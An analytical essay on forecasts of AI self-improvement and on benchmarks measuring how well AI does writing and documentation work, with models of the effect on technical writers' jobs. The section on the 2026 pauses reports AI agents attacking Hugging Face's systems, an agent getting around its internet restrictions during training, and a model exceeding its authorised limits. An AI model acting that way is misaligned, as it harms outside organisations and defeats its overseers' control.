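The best-known forecast that puts dates on these steps is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 and written by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland, and others. In it, AI systems improve themselves until superintelligence arrives within a few years. Lifland says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, which is a lower standard than being likely.

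Their group, the AI Futures Project, has since built an explicit model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) divides into three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. This is the only stage that starts from a measured trend. In the second, AI automates research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. The third is the intelligence explosion.

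The milestone for coding is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) such a system would need. That estimate depends on a judgement about how long a time horizon an Automated Coder must have. Requiring a working year instead of a working month adds 3.6 doublings, or about 14 months at four months per doubling. The project's later modelling also uses AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, both of which can keep rising after METR runs out of long tasks.

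In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* attributes these revisions partly to a change in how METR measures models, the switch to its Time Horizon 1.1 task set, which made the trend steeper. A later update shortened the project's timelines slightly more.

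The two forecasters work together on the same model, yet their forecasts differ by two years, which suggests how much depends on judgement. These forecasts are only for coding, so a date for superintelligence includes this uncertainty as well as uncertainty about the two later stages.

The project has also checked *AI 2027* against events, and estimated that progress in 2025 on the scenario's measurable predictions ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a milestone predicted to take two years would take about three. This is a respectable result for such a specific forecast, and a forecaster who had expected little progress would have done worse. But 2025 was the easy year to predict. The scenario's intelligence explosion comes later, and the 2025 results are only weak evidence about whether it will happen.

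### What the laboratories report

AI companies have begun to publish measurements of how much of their research AI does, and the figures are rising fast. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before early 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

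Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart that shows a similar trend in the dollar value of the computing the company's median researcher uses on coding agents each day. That value rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and about $600 by late August.

Yet Anthropic also reported that it had not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. These findings are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and at no cost, staff could concentrate on the other 74%, and the whole would get done 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work, and to increase it tenfold, 90%. Whatever AI can't do becomes a bottleneck, so automating the last tenth of research matters more to the feedback loop than automating the first half.

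By the same arithmetic, if the share of work that Claude leads kept climbing, the pace would change modestly for a long time and then very quickly as that share approached 100%. A modest effect today is therefore weak evidence against a large one later.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. By OpenAI's estimates, however, its agents succeed on only about a third of the tasks that take a person four to eight hours.

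An intern also works on other people's ideas. Research taste is harder to measure, but Anthropic has compared its models with its researchers on decisions about what to do next in a project. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for the 2025 models. This is progress on the second stage of the AI Futures model, though choosing the next step in a project that a person has set up is still some way from choosing the project itself.

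AI models' results on open research problems are less impressive. METR used a public contest in which programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for about a 4% gain, but the models' contributions were small.

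Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to an apple-picking robot that can reach only the low branches. The robot helps a lot in a fresh orchard but little in one that people have already picked over. This would explain why AI can write most of a company's code yet contribute so little to a contest where the easy gains are gone.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

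The most careful attempt to put these pieces together is by Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists who ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing. They drop the assumption that AI does all the research and measure how much it helps. Their condition is:

(λ/β) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to software) > 1

They take λ/β to be about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Using Epoch's index, they get 6.5 for the last term, so one extra point on the index corresponds to software about 15% more efficient. The loop sustains itself if that extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

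When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI did not clearly speed up programmers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff now estimate that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, which is a little over half of what the condition requires.

The true figure is probably lower than 9% a point. The economists think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would give only about 4%. Research needs computing power as well as labour, so making programmers more productive doesn't speed up research by the same amount. For 9% to be enough, λ/β would have to be about 1.8, well above Epoch's estimate for chess.

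But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from nearly useless to very useful. If the gain rose from twofold to fourfold over the last five of those 16 points, the recent rate would be about 15% per point and the loop would be at the threshold now. The economists think the response has been getting stronger. In a July note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

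Naam finds that the tasks OpenAI's agents complete reliably are short and are getting longer only slowly. If AI were already speeding up research strongly, one would expect to see it at OpenAI, which is among the heaviest users of research agents. Those who expect an intelligence explosion can answer that measured progress in Anthropic's internal models has sped up. They can also answer that self-amplification may start before it is visible, but this reply is weaker because it could explain away any result, at least for a while.

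In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others published a joint paper on the subject. According to some of its tentative extrapolations, by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. This bears more on the first added premise, that AI takes over research, than on whether the results would compound. Hinton has been less precise about longer-term progress. In June he told Fortune (2026) that AI would match Albert Einstein, "maybe not in the next few years" but within about 20.

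### Better at research, or better at everything?

If the loop does pass the threshold, AI would rapidly get better at whatever speeds up AI research, which is mostly programming and optimising measurable quantities. To reach superintelligence, it would also have to get better at nearly everything else.

Cunningham and colleagues separate these two kinds of ability and show that one can accelerate without the other. They think narrow skills are more likely to accelerate in the near term. This would happen in fields such as software and mathematics, where a computer can check the result, so even a successful research loop might do little for documentation at first.

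In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to become dependable at many things it used to manage only occasionally, but not so intelligent that it transforms whole fields. On this view, the steep benchmark curves show many separate skills improving, and it is a mistake to treat them as one rising "intelligence".

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, goes further and argues that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. If he is right, extrapolating their progress doesn't lead to claim (c). A decent reply is that the feedback loop only requires language models to be good enough at research to discover what would lead to superintelligence. For example, a system built to improve benchmark scores might find a method that lets AI learn from far fewer examples, which could help in every field.

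The reply assumes that AI that is good at incremental research will also make conceptual breakthroughs. The evidence so far is mostly of incremental gains, so LeCun's objection is a reason for doubt but not a refutation.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, disputed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. The feedback loop could run without AGI, because an AI could take over much of AI research while failing at things any office worker can do. Marcus's objection does count against the argument that AGI is already here and superintelligence must therefore be next.

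### The pauses of 2026

Every curve so far shows what happens if companies continue training without pause, but in 2026 they sometimes paused. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

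In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The company then said it would pause other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. Research agents rely on tools, so such a pause stops the feedback loop as well as the next product. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

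These interruptions are short relative to the trend. When time horizons double every four months, two weeks is about an eighth of a doubling, and a pause at one company doesn't require its competitors to stop. The interruptions matter because they resulted from agents becoming capable enough to break into other organisations' systems. If more capable models cause worse incidents, the pauses should get longer as the software improves, which would slow research, whereas the feedback formula assumes that better software speeds it up. Competition could also lead companies to resume sooner. METR's and Epoch's data don't show which effect will be stronger.

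### Where this leaves claim (c)

The trends make claim (c), that superintelligence arrives soon, more credible than it was a few years ago, but they don't imply it. The premise that AI will do most of the work of AI research has growing support and could plausibly come true before 2030. Whether the improvements will compound is close to an open question. Published estimates of the research loop's strength fall on both sides of the threshold for compounding, and the best calibration for current models puts it at about half that threshold or less. There is even less evidence that such a loop would produce superhuman ability across nearly all cognitive work.

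One forecaster could reasonably give (c) a substantial probability and another a very small one, even if they agree on every point on METR's chart. They would disagree about λ, β and ρ, or about how often companies will stop. A technical writer who hears that the trend implies superintelligence in 2028 can ask which values the speaker is assuming. Claim (a), about hiring and pay, doesn't depend on these values.

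## How well AI does writing and documentation tasks

METR's time horizons are based mostly on programming tasks, so they don't show how well AI writes a manual or edits an article. Several newer tests use paid work from other occupations, including some writing. The best scores on these tests range from 16% to 74%, largely because the tests cover different kinds of work and have different pass marks.

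### Blind comparisons with professionals

The broadest of these benchmarks is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI published in September 2025. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which include editors and journalists but not technical writers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually some files, and the finished product that a professional made. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

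OpenAI's published results use 220 of these tasks, five from each occupation. Experts in the occupation compare the professional's work with the AI's, both unlabeled, and choose the better one or call a tie. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which they rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate in September 2025, at 47.6%.

By February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) add that Claude Opus 4.6 might score higher, because it beat a related OpenAI model on another company's version of the test. More capable models have come out since, so 74% probably understates what the best ones can do now.

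One *GDPval* task involves writing documentation, even though the list of occupations leaves out technical writers. In this task, shown on Patwardhan and colleagues' 2026 poster about *GDPval*, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write the standard procedure for booking members' accommodation, as a branded PDF that colleagues can follow. The model receives the steps in one file and the screenshots in another. A technical writer would normally have to gather both, perhaps by watching a colleague make a booking. The test starts after that work is done, so it measures whether AI can turn complete information into a clear document.

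Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude matched or outdid professionals on tasks that account for much of an editor's work, but it gives no figure. Even an exact figure would be of limited use, because with only five tasks per occupation, one unusual task can move the result by 20 percentage points.

AI work that loses a comparison with a professional's can still be useful. OpenAI gave other experts the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost and asked how bad the failures were. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In another 23%, they disagreed with the first experts and preferred GPT-5's version. The remaining half or so were acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

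Suppose the documentation department from the first section gave all 400 of its yearly documents to a model with a 74% win-or-tie rate. The model would lose on 104 of them. If its failures were as serious as GPT-5's, about 30 documents would be unfit for use, and about three of those would be dangerous. GPT-5 is an older model, so these numbers only illustrate the scale. Somebody would have to check all 400 documents, because nobody would know in advance which 30 were bad. GDPval's experts took 109 minutes on average to review one piece of AI work, compared with 404 minutes to do the task themselves.

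The comparisons were also not fully blind, because a model's style could reveal which work it had produced. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts judging the same product agreed only 71% of the time. Brand and Burnham point out that OpenAI says little about how it got the graders to judge as a paying customer would, instead of reacting to surface qualities. Fluent prose can make a poor document look finished, so this matters for writing tasks.

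### Plain text and formatted documents

AI models score lowest on GDPval when the product is plain text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of plain-text comparisons and GPT-5 won 22%. Claude won 46% on PDFs, 45% on spreadsheets and 48% on slide presentations.

These rates probably exclude ties, because Patwardhan and colleagues define win rate that way in their cost calculations. If so, GPT-5's 22% should be compared with its overall win rate of 39%, not a win-or-tie rate. The gap is still large, and OpenAI doesn't explain it.

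The Decoder suspects that graders can be swayed by an attractive slide or a tidy table even if the content is no better, an advantage that plain text removes. The results fit this guess, since Claude was better than GPT-5 at visual presentation and its score fell further on plain text. If The Decoder is right, the headline scores overstate how well the 2025 models wrote.

Another possibility is that the plain-text tasks are harder. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that they come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work. One GDPval task is to email a reply to a citizen's question about a government savings plan. The writer has to find the rules on the web and explain them to a layperson, which may be harder than filling in a spreadsheet. The plain-text figures also probably rest on a few dozen tasks at most, since PDFs, spreadsheets and miscellaneous formats make up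 over 80% of the products.

The low scores are more relevant to copywriters, who often deliver only text, than to technical writers. A manual's layout helps people use it, so a grader who rewards clear headings and well-placed screenshots is judging part of the technical writer's job. Claude's 46% on PDFs is therefore the better guide for technical writing.

Both figures predate current models. The best overall win rate among OpenAI's models rose from 39% with GPT-5 to 60% with GPT-5.2 Pro. If the win rate on plain text rose in the same proportion, it would have reached about a third by early 2026, but we can't tell from the overall rate whether it did.

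### What counts as good enough

Even if a model's work is usually judged worse than an experienced professional's, it may be good enough for a customer who wants something cheaper, such as a shop that needs fifty product descriptions. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring whether AI's work is good enough. The MIT FutureTech group took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the O*NET occupational database and collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI's work by experienced workers.

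In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded at roughly 60% of tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they succeeded at more than 70%. Mertens and colleagues expect that, if recent trends continue, AI will complete most text-based tasks at "minimally sufficient quality" 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

A simple extrapolation gives a similar result. The success rate rose from 60% to 70% in 15 months, so the odds of success rose from 1.5:1 to about 2.3:1, a factor of about 1.56. At the same rate, the odds would reach 11:1 by the start of 2030, which is a success rate of 92%. This calculation uses only two data points and assumes that the last failures are no harder to eliminate than the earlier ones, which may not be true.

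Mertens and colleagues find that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks at once (the "rising tides" of the title), rather than jumping abruptly from failure to success on a narrow group of tasks (the "crashing waves"). This suggests that AI drafts of all kinds of documents will need fewer corrections each year, and that no single duty of a technical writer is likely to disappear overnight. Employment could still change suddenly. If many employers are waiting until AI drafts are usable nine times out of ten, gradual improvement could lead them all to reconsider staffing at about the same time.

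The researchers chose tasks that a language model could at least attempt in text, so a 70% success rate doesn't mean that AI can do 70% of a job. They presumably left out parts of technical writing such as interviewing production staff and observing a machine. The rate therefore applies mainly to the part of technical writing that is closest to what language models do.

### The Remote Labor Index excludes writing

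*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) appears to show that AI can do very little paid work. The researchers collected 240 finished projects, mostly by buying them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, and gave AI agents the same briefs and files that the freelancers had worked from. Three evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent's automation rate, the share of its projects that passed, was 2.5%, or six projects.

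Less than a year later, the best rate had risen to 15.8%, or 38 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports this rate for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

Low scores such as the 15.8% are almost no evidence that writing jobs are safe, because the researchers left writing out. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing, business writing and copywriting when they collected projects, and the final set has none from Upwork's other writing category, editing and proofreading. They reasoned that many content-writing projects "can already be solved by AIs", so including them would have revealed little. The remaining projects were mostly design, 3D modelling, video, audio and architecture.

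The exclusion is some evidence about writing, since it reflects the judgement of researchers who were looking for work that AI couldn't do. It is only a judgement, though, because they give no success rate for the excluded projects, and "many" could mean 30% or 90%. Their other results support it. Report writing was among the tasks that AI agents did well in 2025, and one project the agents completed was a pair of Halloween advertisements for Facebook, although the client had supplied the wording.

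This is compatible with the low plain-text scores on GDPval from the same year because the standards are different. GDPval's graders compared AI's work with that of a professional chosen for long experience, while a client for content writing may only need an acceptable article within a few days. About half of the GPT-5 outputs that lost on GDPval were still acceptable, and a client with a small budget would probably have used many of them.

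The index is more informative about the parts of documentation that aren't prose, such as illustrations, animation and video. Its projects include a one-minute animated advertisement that explains how a tree-care company works and a set of product animations for earbuds. AI used to fail at such projects in basic ways. In 2025, about 36% of its outputs were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. Fable 5's outputs are much better, but the Center for AI Safety says that none of the three it shows as examples would pass as finished work.

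The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% also overstates how much the models themselves improved. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had a one-hour limit and little of the software they needed. The latest ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Employers can give AI the same setup, so the higher rate still describes the results they could get. The rise is a less reliable guide to the next year's progress, because the time limit and the missing software can only be fixed once.

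### Longer tasks are not always harder

A finding from the Remote Labor Index creates a problem for forecasts based on time horizons. METR's method is based on the assumption that AI succeeds less often at tasks that take people longer, but on the index, its success rate stays flat or rises slightly as human time increases. AI still can't complete some projects that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game, yet it finishes some digital art and programming work in minutes that would take a person hours.

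If the automation rate is around 16% for both short and long projects, it isn't 50% at any project length, so the index provides no time horizon to extrapolate. The Center for AI Safety therefore reports the automation rate.

GDPval's results look more like METR's. Models win most often on tasks that take people less than two hours, and their win rates decline steadily as the tasks get longer. The most likely explanation is that GDPval's tasks are more alike than those in the Remote Labor Index. Most of GDPval's tasks involve research and writing, so a longer task tends to require more of the same work and give the model more chances to leave something out. The Remote Labor Index mixes trades that have little in common, so the kind of work affects the results more than its length does.

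If that is right, tests of writing might yield a separate time horizon. But human time would be a poor measure of difficulty for some documents. A 300-page parts catalogue takes people weeks to compile because there are many parts, but AI might do it more easily than a one-page safety warning that two engineers disagree about.

### What an error rate counts

Technical writing has to be accurate, so it matters that language models sometimes hallucinate, or state things that aren't true. In a later version of the GDPval paper, Patwardhan and colleagues give some of the few figures on factual errors from realistic professional tasks. They used a model to sort graders' written reasons for preferring one deliverable over the other. Graders mentioned factual errors in 2.2% of GPT-5's deliverables, 2.7% of Claude Opus 4.1's, 3.2% of Grok 4's and 3.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

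The first figure is the share of whole products for which a grader gave a factual error as a reason, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 hallucinates 2% of the time. It leaves out errors that the grader missed or thought too minor to mention, so the true share of products with errors is probably higher. The models also had reference files for many tasks and could often search the web. A model that had to rely on its training alone would probably make more mistakes.

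The rate also covers a whole product, whatever its length. Other rates measure the share of individual statements that are false, or the share of difficult questions answered incorrectly, and the results can be very different. If a manual has 200 factual statements, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, it will contain two errors on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. A company could truthfully report an error rate of either 1% or 87% for the same model, depending on whether it counted false statements or manuals with at least one error.

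Patwardhan and colleagues don't give a matching rate for the professionals, who also make mistakes, so readers can't conclude from the figures that AI is less accurate than a person. The models lost fewer points to factual errors than to omissions. Graders complained about missing required content in 3.8% to 8.2% of products, depending on the model. In a set of instructions, a missing step can do as much damage as a false one, and it is harder to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong.

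Employers who have one AI check another's work to save the cost of human checking may accept work that people would reject. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on four older models matched that of the human evaluators. On two newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%.

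The judge's main weakness was operating design software, which it would rarely need to do when checking a help page, so AI might check text better than it checks 3D models. But it can only compare a help page with the information it has, so if the developer's notes are wrong, it will pass a draft that follows them faithfully.

### One documentation job, step by step

The tests cover some parts of a documentation job much better than others. Suppose a payments company adds a command for canceling a scheduled payment to its API (application programming interface), the set of commands other companies' programs use to access its service. The developer's notes describe the command but leave out what happens if the money has already gone out. A technical writer has to write a page about the feature and can ask the developer questions.

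A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, covers some of the work that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out. The company Mercor built it from 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The tasks take an expert about two hours on average. None of these fields is a writing occupation, but about 90% of the answers are text. Each task comes with a realistic set of files, many from other clients or projects, so the model has to work out which ones are relevant. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score in February 2026, at 30%.

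| Step in the job | Do the three benchmarks cover it? |
|---|---|
| Find out that the feature exists and needs a page | No. Every task begins with an assignment. |
| Find the right notes among the company's files | Partly. APEX-Agents includes irrelevant files. |
| Notice that the notes don't mention late cancellations | Barely. The tasks are meant to be complete. |
| Ask the developer and understand the answer | No. There is nobody to ask. |
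| Try the command to confirm the answer | No. GDPval leaves out companies' own software, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out clients' live systems. |
| Write the page | Yes, in GDPval, though for other occupations. |
| Add a diagram | Partly. The Remote Labor Index includes graphics. |
| Correct older pages that the new feature has made wrong | Partly. GDPval includes editors' tasks, but the request supplies the context. |

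The steps without coverage may not take long. A good writer might spend ten minutes asking the developer when it becomes too late to cancel a payment, and two hours writing the page. If she doesn't ask, customers will read that they can cancel a payment but won't learn the deadline. The page could still be beautifully written, and it would probably do well in a blind comparison if the graders had the same incomplete notes.

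In one GDPval experiment, OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their original length, removing hints about where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the context. The missing details were easier to recover than those in the payments example because the data were still in the files.

Experts rated 89% of the tasks in OpenAI's benchmark as well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work. This suggests that the full-length requests are realistic for those tasks. However, OpenAI left out work that depends on communication between people or on extensive unwritten knowledge, so the ratings don't cover assignments that start with incomplete notes.

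### Can access to code and tickets close the gap?

Brand and Burnham conclude that even a perfect score on all three benchmarks wouldn't imply the automation of whole jobs. On these benchmarks, the model gets one request and returns one result, with no conversation and no wider knowledge of the company. They instead expect high scores to mean that workers do less of the execution themselves and spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

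Suppose an AI writes a good page 74% of the time when it has all the facts, but gets all the facts only half the time. It then produces a good page 37% of the time. Perfecting its writing would raise that to 50%, while perfecting its fact-finding would raise it to 74%. The 50% rate for fact-finding is hypothetical, but whatever the true rate is, better drafting can't raise the share of good pages above it. GDPval measures only drafting, so its score could keep rising while the number of usable pages hardly changes.

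The best objection to this argument is that an employer can let AI look for information instead of giving it a fixed set of documents. Agents that write software already work directly in a company's code. A documentation agent with the same access could see from the record of changes that the cancellation command had been added, and read in the code what the command does after the money has been sent. It could also search the company's tickets, where staff record bugs, requests and decisions, and try the command if it had a test account. Most of the fact-finding in the payments example would then be reading, which AI does well.

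This objection is strong for software documentation, because much of what the writer needs is already on a computer, but weaker for the manual of a physical machine, where someone may have to discover that a bolt is out of reach. The APEX-Agents result is a reason for caution in both cases, because Opus 4.6 had the files it needed and still failed seven tasks in ten. The result probably understates AI's ability, since the designers refined the tasks to be hard for models, and Brand and Burnham think the benchmark's awkward set of 79 tools held the models back. But it does show that a model with access to the right file may still fail to find it or use it correctly.

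Code shows what software does, but a writer often needs to know what it is supposed to do. Suppose a command to cancel a payment reports success even when the payment has already gone out. This could be a bug, or deliberate because the company issues a refund the next day. If nobody wrote the reason down, an AI agent can describe the behaviour accurately and still mislead customers. A writer who asks about it might learn of the refund or get the bug fixed before any customer encounters it.

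An agent could also ask the developer, since sending a message is technically trivial. But it would need to recognise that the behaviour was odd, decide that it was worth an engineer's time, and notice if the answer didn't settle the matter. A benchmark that supplies all the information at the start can't measure these skills. Current scores therefore support a fairly confident claim that AI can draft most routine documents from complete information, but the half of a technical writer's job that involves gathering that information remains almost untested.

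## From hours saved to jobs lost

Even if AI can draft most routine documents, the number of writers won't necessarily fall. That number depends on how many hours of human work each document takes and how many documents people want.

### The simplest case

Suppose AI cuts the human hours per document to a fraction q of their old level. If it can help with 60% of the hours and saves half of those, it removes 30% of the total, so q is 0.7. Suppose also that writers' pay is the only cost of a document, that their hourly pay stays the same, and that the producer passes the whole saving on to customers. The price then also falls to q times its old level.

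The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. If ε is the same at every price, the number of documents rises to q^(−ε) times its old level. Multiplying the hours per document by the number of documents gives employment relative to its old level:

employment = q × q^(−ε) = q^(1−ε)

| Elasticity of demand | Change in jobs at q = 0.7 | Change in jobs at q = 0.4 |
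|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −16% | −37% |
| 1 | none | none |
| 1.5 | +20% | +58% |

At an elasticity of 1, customers spend the same total as before, which pays for the same number of hours. In this case, the hypothetical department in the first section kept all five writers.

Saving more time makes the effect on jobs larger but doesn't change its direction. Proof that AI saves 60% of writers' hours rather than 30% still wouldn't show whether there will be fewer writers.

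This stops being true at full automation, where employment goes to zero whatever ε is. With q at zero and ε above 1, the formula multiplies zero hours per document by an infinite number of documents. In practice, computing costs money, so the price stays above zero, the number of documents stays finite, and the total hours of work are zero.

Employment could grow for a long time before that happens. Suppose computing costs 2% of a document's old price and ε is 1.5. Employment is then q × (q + 0.02)^(−1.5), which peaks at 2.7 times its original level when AI has taken over 96% of the hours. It is still 1.9 times the original level at 99%, but only a third of it at 99.9%. Rising employment therefore wouldn't prove that writing jobs were safe. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), a report for OpenAI, also allows for a point at which automation makes output so abundant that it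 "overwhelms demand elasticity".

### Where the assumptions fail

Good measurements of the elasticity of demand for documentation are hard to find. Richmond asked an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, how much more of each occupation's output people would buy over two to three years if it became 10% cheaper. He classes editors as "somewhat elastic". Home health aides, at 0.8, are among his least elastic occupations, so the figure for editors is presumably higher and may be close to 1, the point at which the effect on jobs changes direction. Richmond warns that these values are rough proxies, and a language model's estimates are a poor substitute for data on what customers buy when prices fall.

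Writers' pay is rarely the only cost. Suppose it makes up half the price of an illustrated, printed manual. If q is 0.7, the price falls by 15% instead of 30%. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers then buy 28% more manuals, and writers' employment falls by 11% instead of rising by 20%. The result is the same if writers' pay makes up the whole price but an agency keeps half the saving as profit. In both cases, the elasticity would have to be about 2.2 to keep employment steady.

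A lot of documentation has no price of its own. If the manual accounts for 1% of the cost of a dishwasher, making the manual 30% cheaper lowers the cost of the dishwasher by 0.3%, and hardly anyone will buy a dishwasher because of that. Demand for documentation depends instead on the manufacturer's managers. If they want one manual per product, ε is zero and the company needs 30% fewer hours, which could eliminate three writing jobs in ten. If they give the department a fixed budget and it spends all of it, ε is 1 and nobody loses a job.

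AI may also change who writes the documents. An engineer who used to send notes to a technical writer may now have AI turn them into a help page and check the page herself. The company still pays someone to work on documentation, but it no longer employs a technical writer. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) describes the general case, in which employers redistribute tasks and the more expert job can survive while the less expert job that used to include the automated task disappears. Engineers are well placed to take over because they know the product, and AI most often lacks that knowledge. Writers could equally use AI to take work from illustrators, and Gans's theory doesn't show which is more common.

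Hourly pay can change too. Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (Agglomerations) that employment may rise while wages fall, because expertise becomes less scarce. If AI lets many more people produce acceptable advertising copy, there could be more copywriters, each earning less.

### How much time AI saves on writing

The best-known measurement of q for writing, now mostly of historical interest, comes from Noy and Zhang's 2023 paper *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. Access cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%. Noy told MIT News that the speed gains would be smaller in real jobs, where people have to check facts and write the prompts.

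Later research mostly supports him. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and found productivity gains of 20–60% in controlled experiments and 15–30% in workplace experiments. Over 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. They also warn that some of the gains may come from "passive pasting", or handing in the AI's output unchanged. This gives reason to doubt that the participants became better writers, though an employer might take it as evidence that the task doesn't need a writer.

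One of the largest workplace trials tested Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word and other office programs. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), which covers more than 6,000 workers at 56 companies, reports that workers who used the tool finished documents 12% faster. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), which looks separately at regular users of Word, finds a much smaller time saving than Noy and Zhang did, and its results are also consistent with no saving.

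The largest saving was on documents that colleagues also edited, which workers with Copilot finished about 25% sooner, in nine days instead of 12. But these are calendar days, and a document that spends three fewer days waiting for comments may take just as many hours of work. Workers with Copilot completed no more documents than those without it. Inelastic demand for documents would produce this result, although individual employees rarely decide how many documents their company needs.

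Average savings across all kinds of work are smaller still. Respondents to the survey in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reported saving 9.8% of their time on developing educational materials, but an average of 1.9% across 156 tasks. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a 2024 Danish study in which AI chatbot users in eleven occupations reported saving 2.8% of their working hours. Most of these people don't write for a living, and the Danish figure predates today's models.

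The largest savings come from companies that have built a process around one kind of document. *A Chain-of-Thought Prompt Engineering Framework for Automated Technical Specification Generation* (2026) describes 15 specifications for software that connects a company's systems. Writing them took 300 hours instead of 793, or 62% less time, and each took at least 50% less. Four of the earlier times were estimates, but excluding those documents barely changes the result.

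The 300 hours exclude the time spent preparing the prompts and examples. The company saved about 33 hours per document, so if the preparation took 200 hours, it would have recovered that time after about six specifications. A company that needed only two such documents would have lost time.

*Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports an even larger time saving on summaries for applications to begin testing a drug in people. AI tools produced first drafts in 3.7 and 2.6 hours, compared with an estimated 100 hours by hand. But if drafting were half the work on such a summary, cutting drafting time by 97% would still leave 51.5% of the total hours.

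| Evidence | q | Change in jobs at ε = 0.5 | Change in jobs at ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical specifications | 0.38 | −38% | +63% |
| Short writing tasks with ChatGPT, 2023 | 0.60 | −23% | +29% |
| Office documents with Copilot | 0.88 | −6% | +7% |
| All work in eleven Danish occupations | 0.97 | −1% | +1% |

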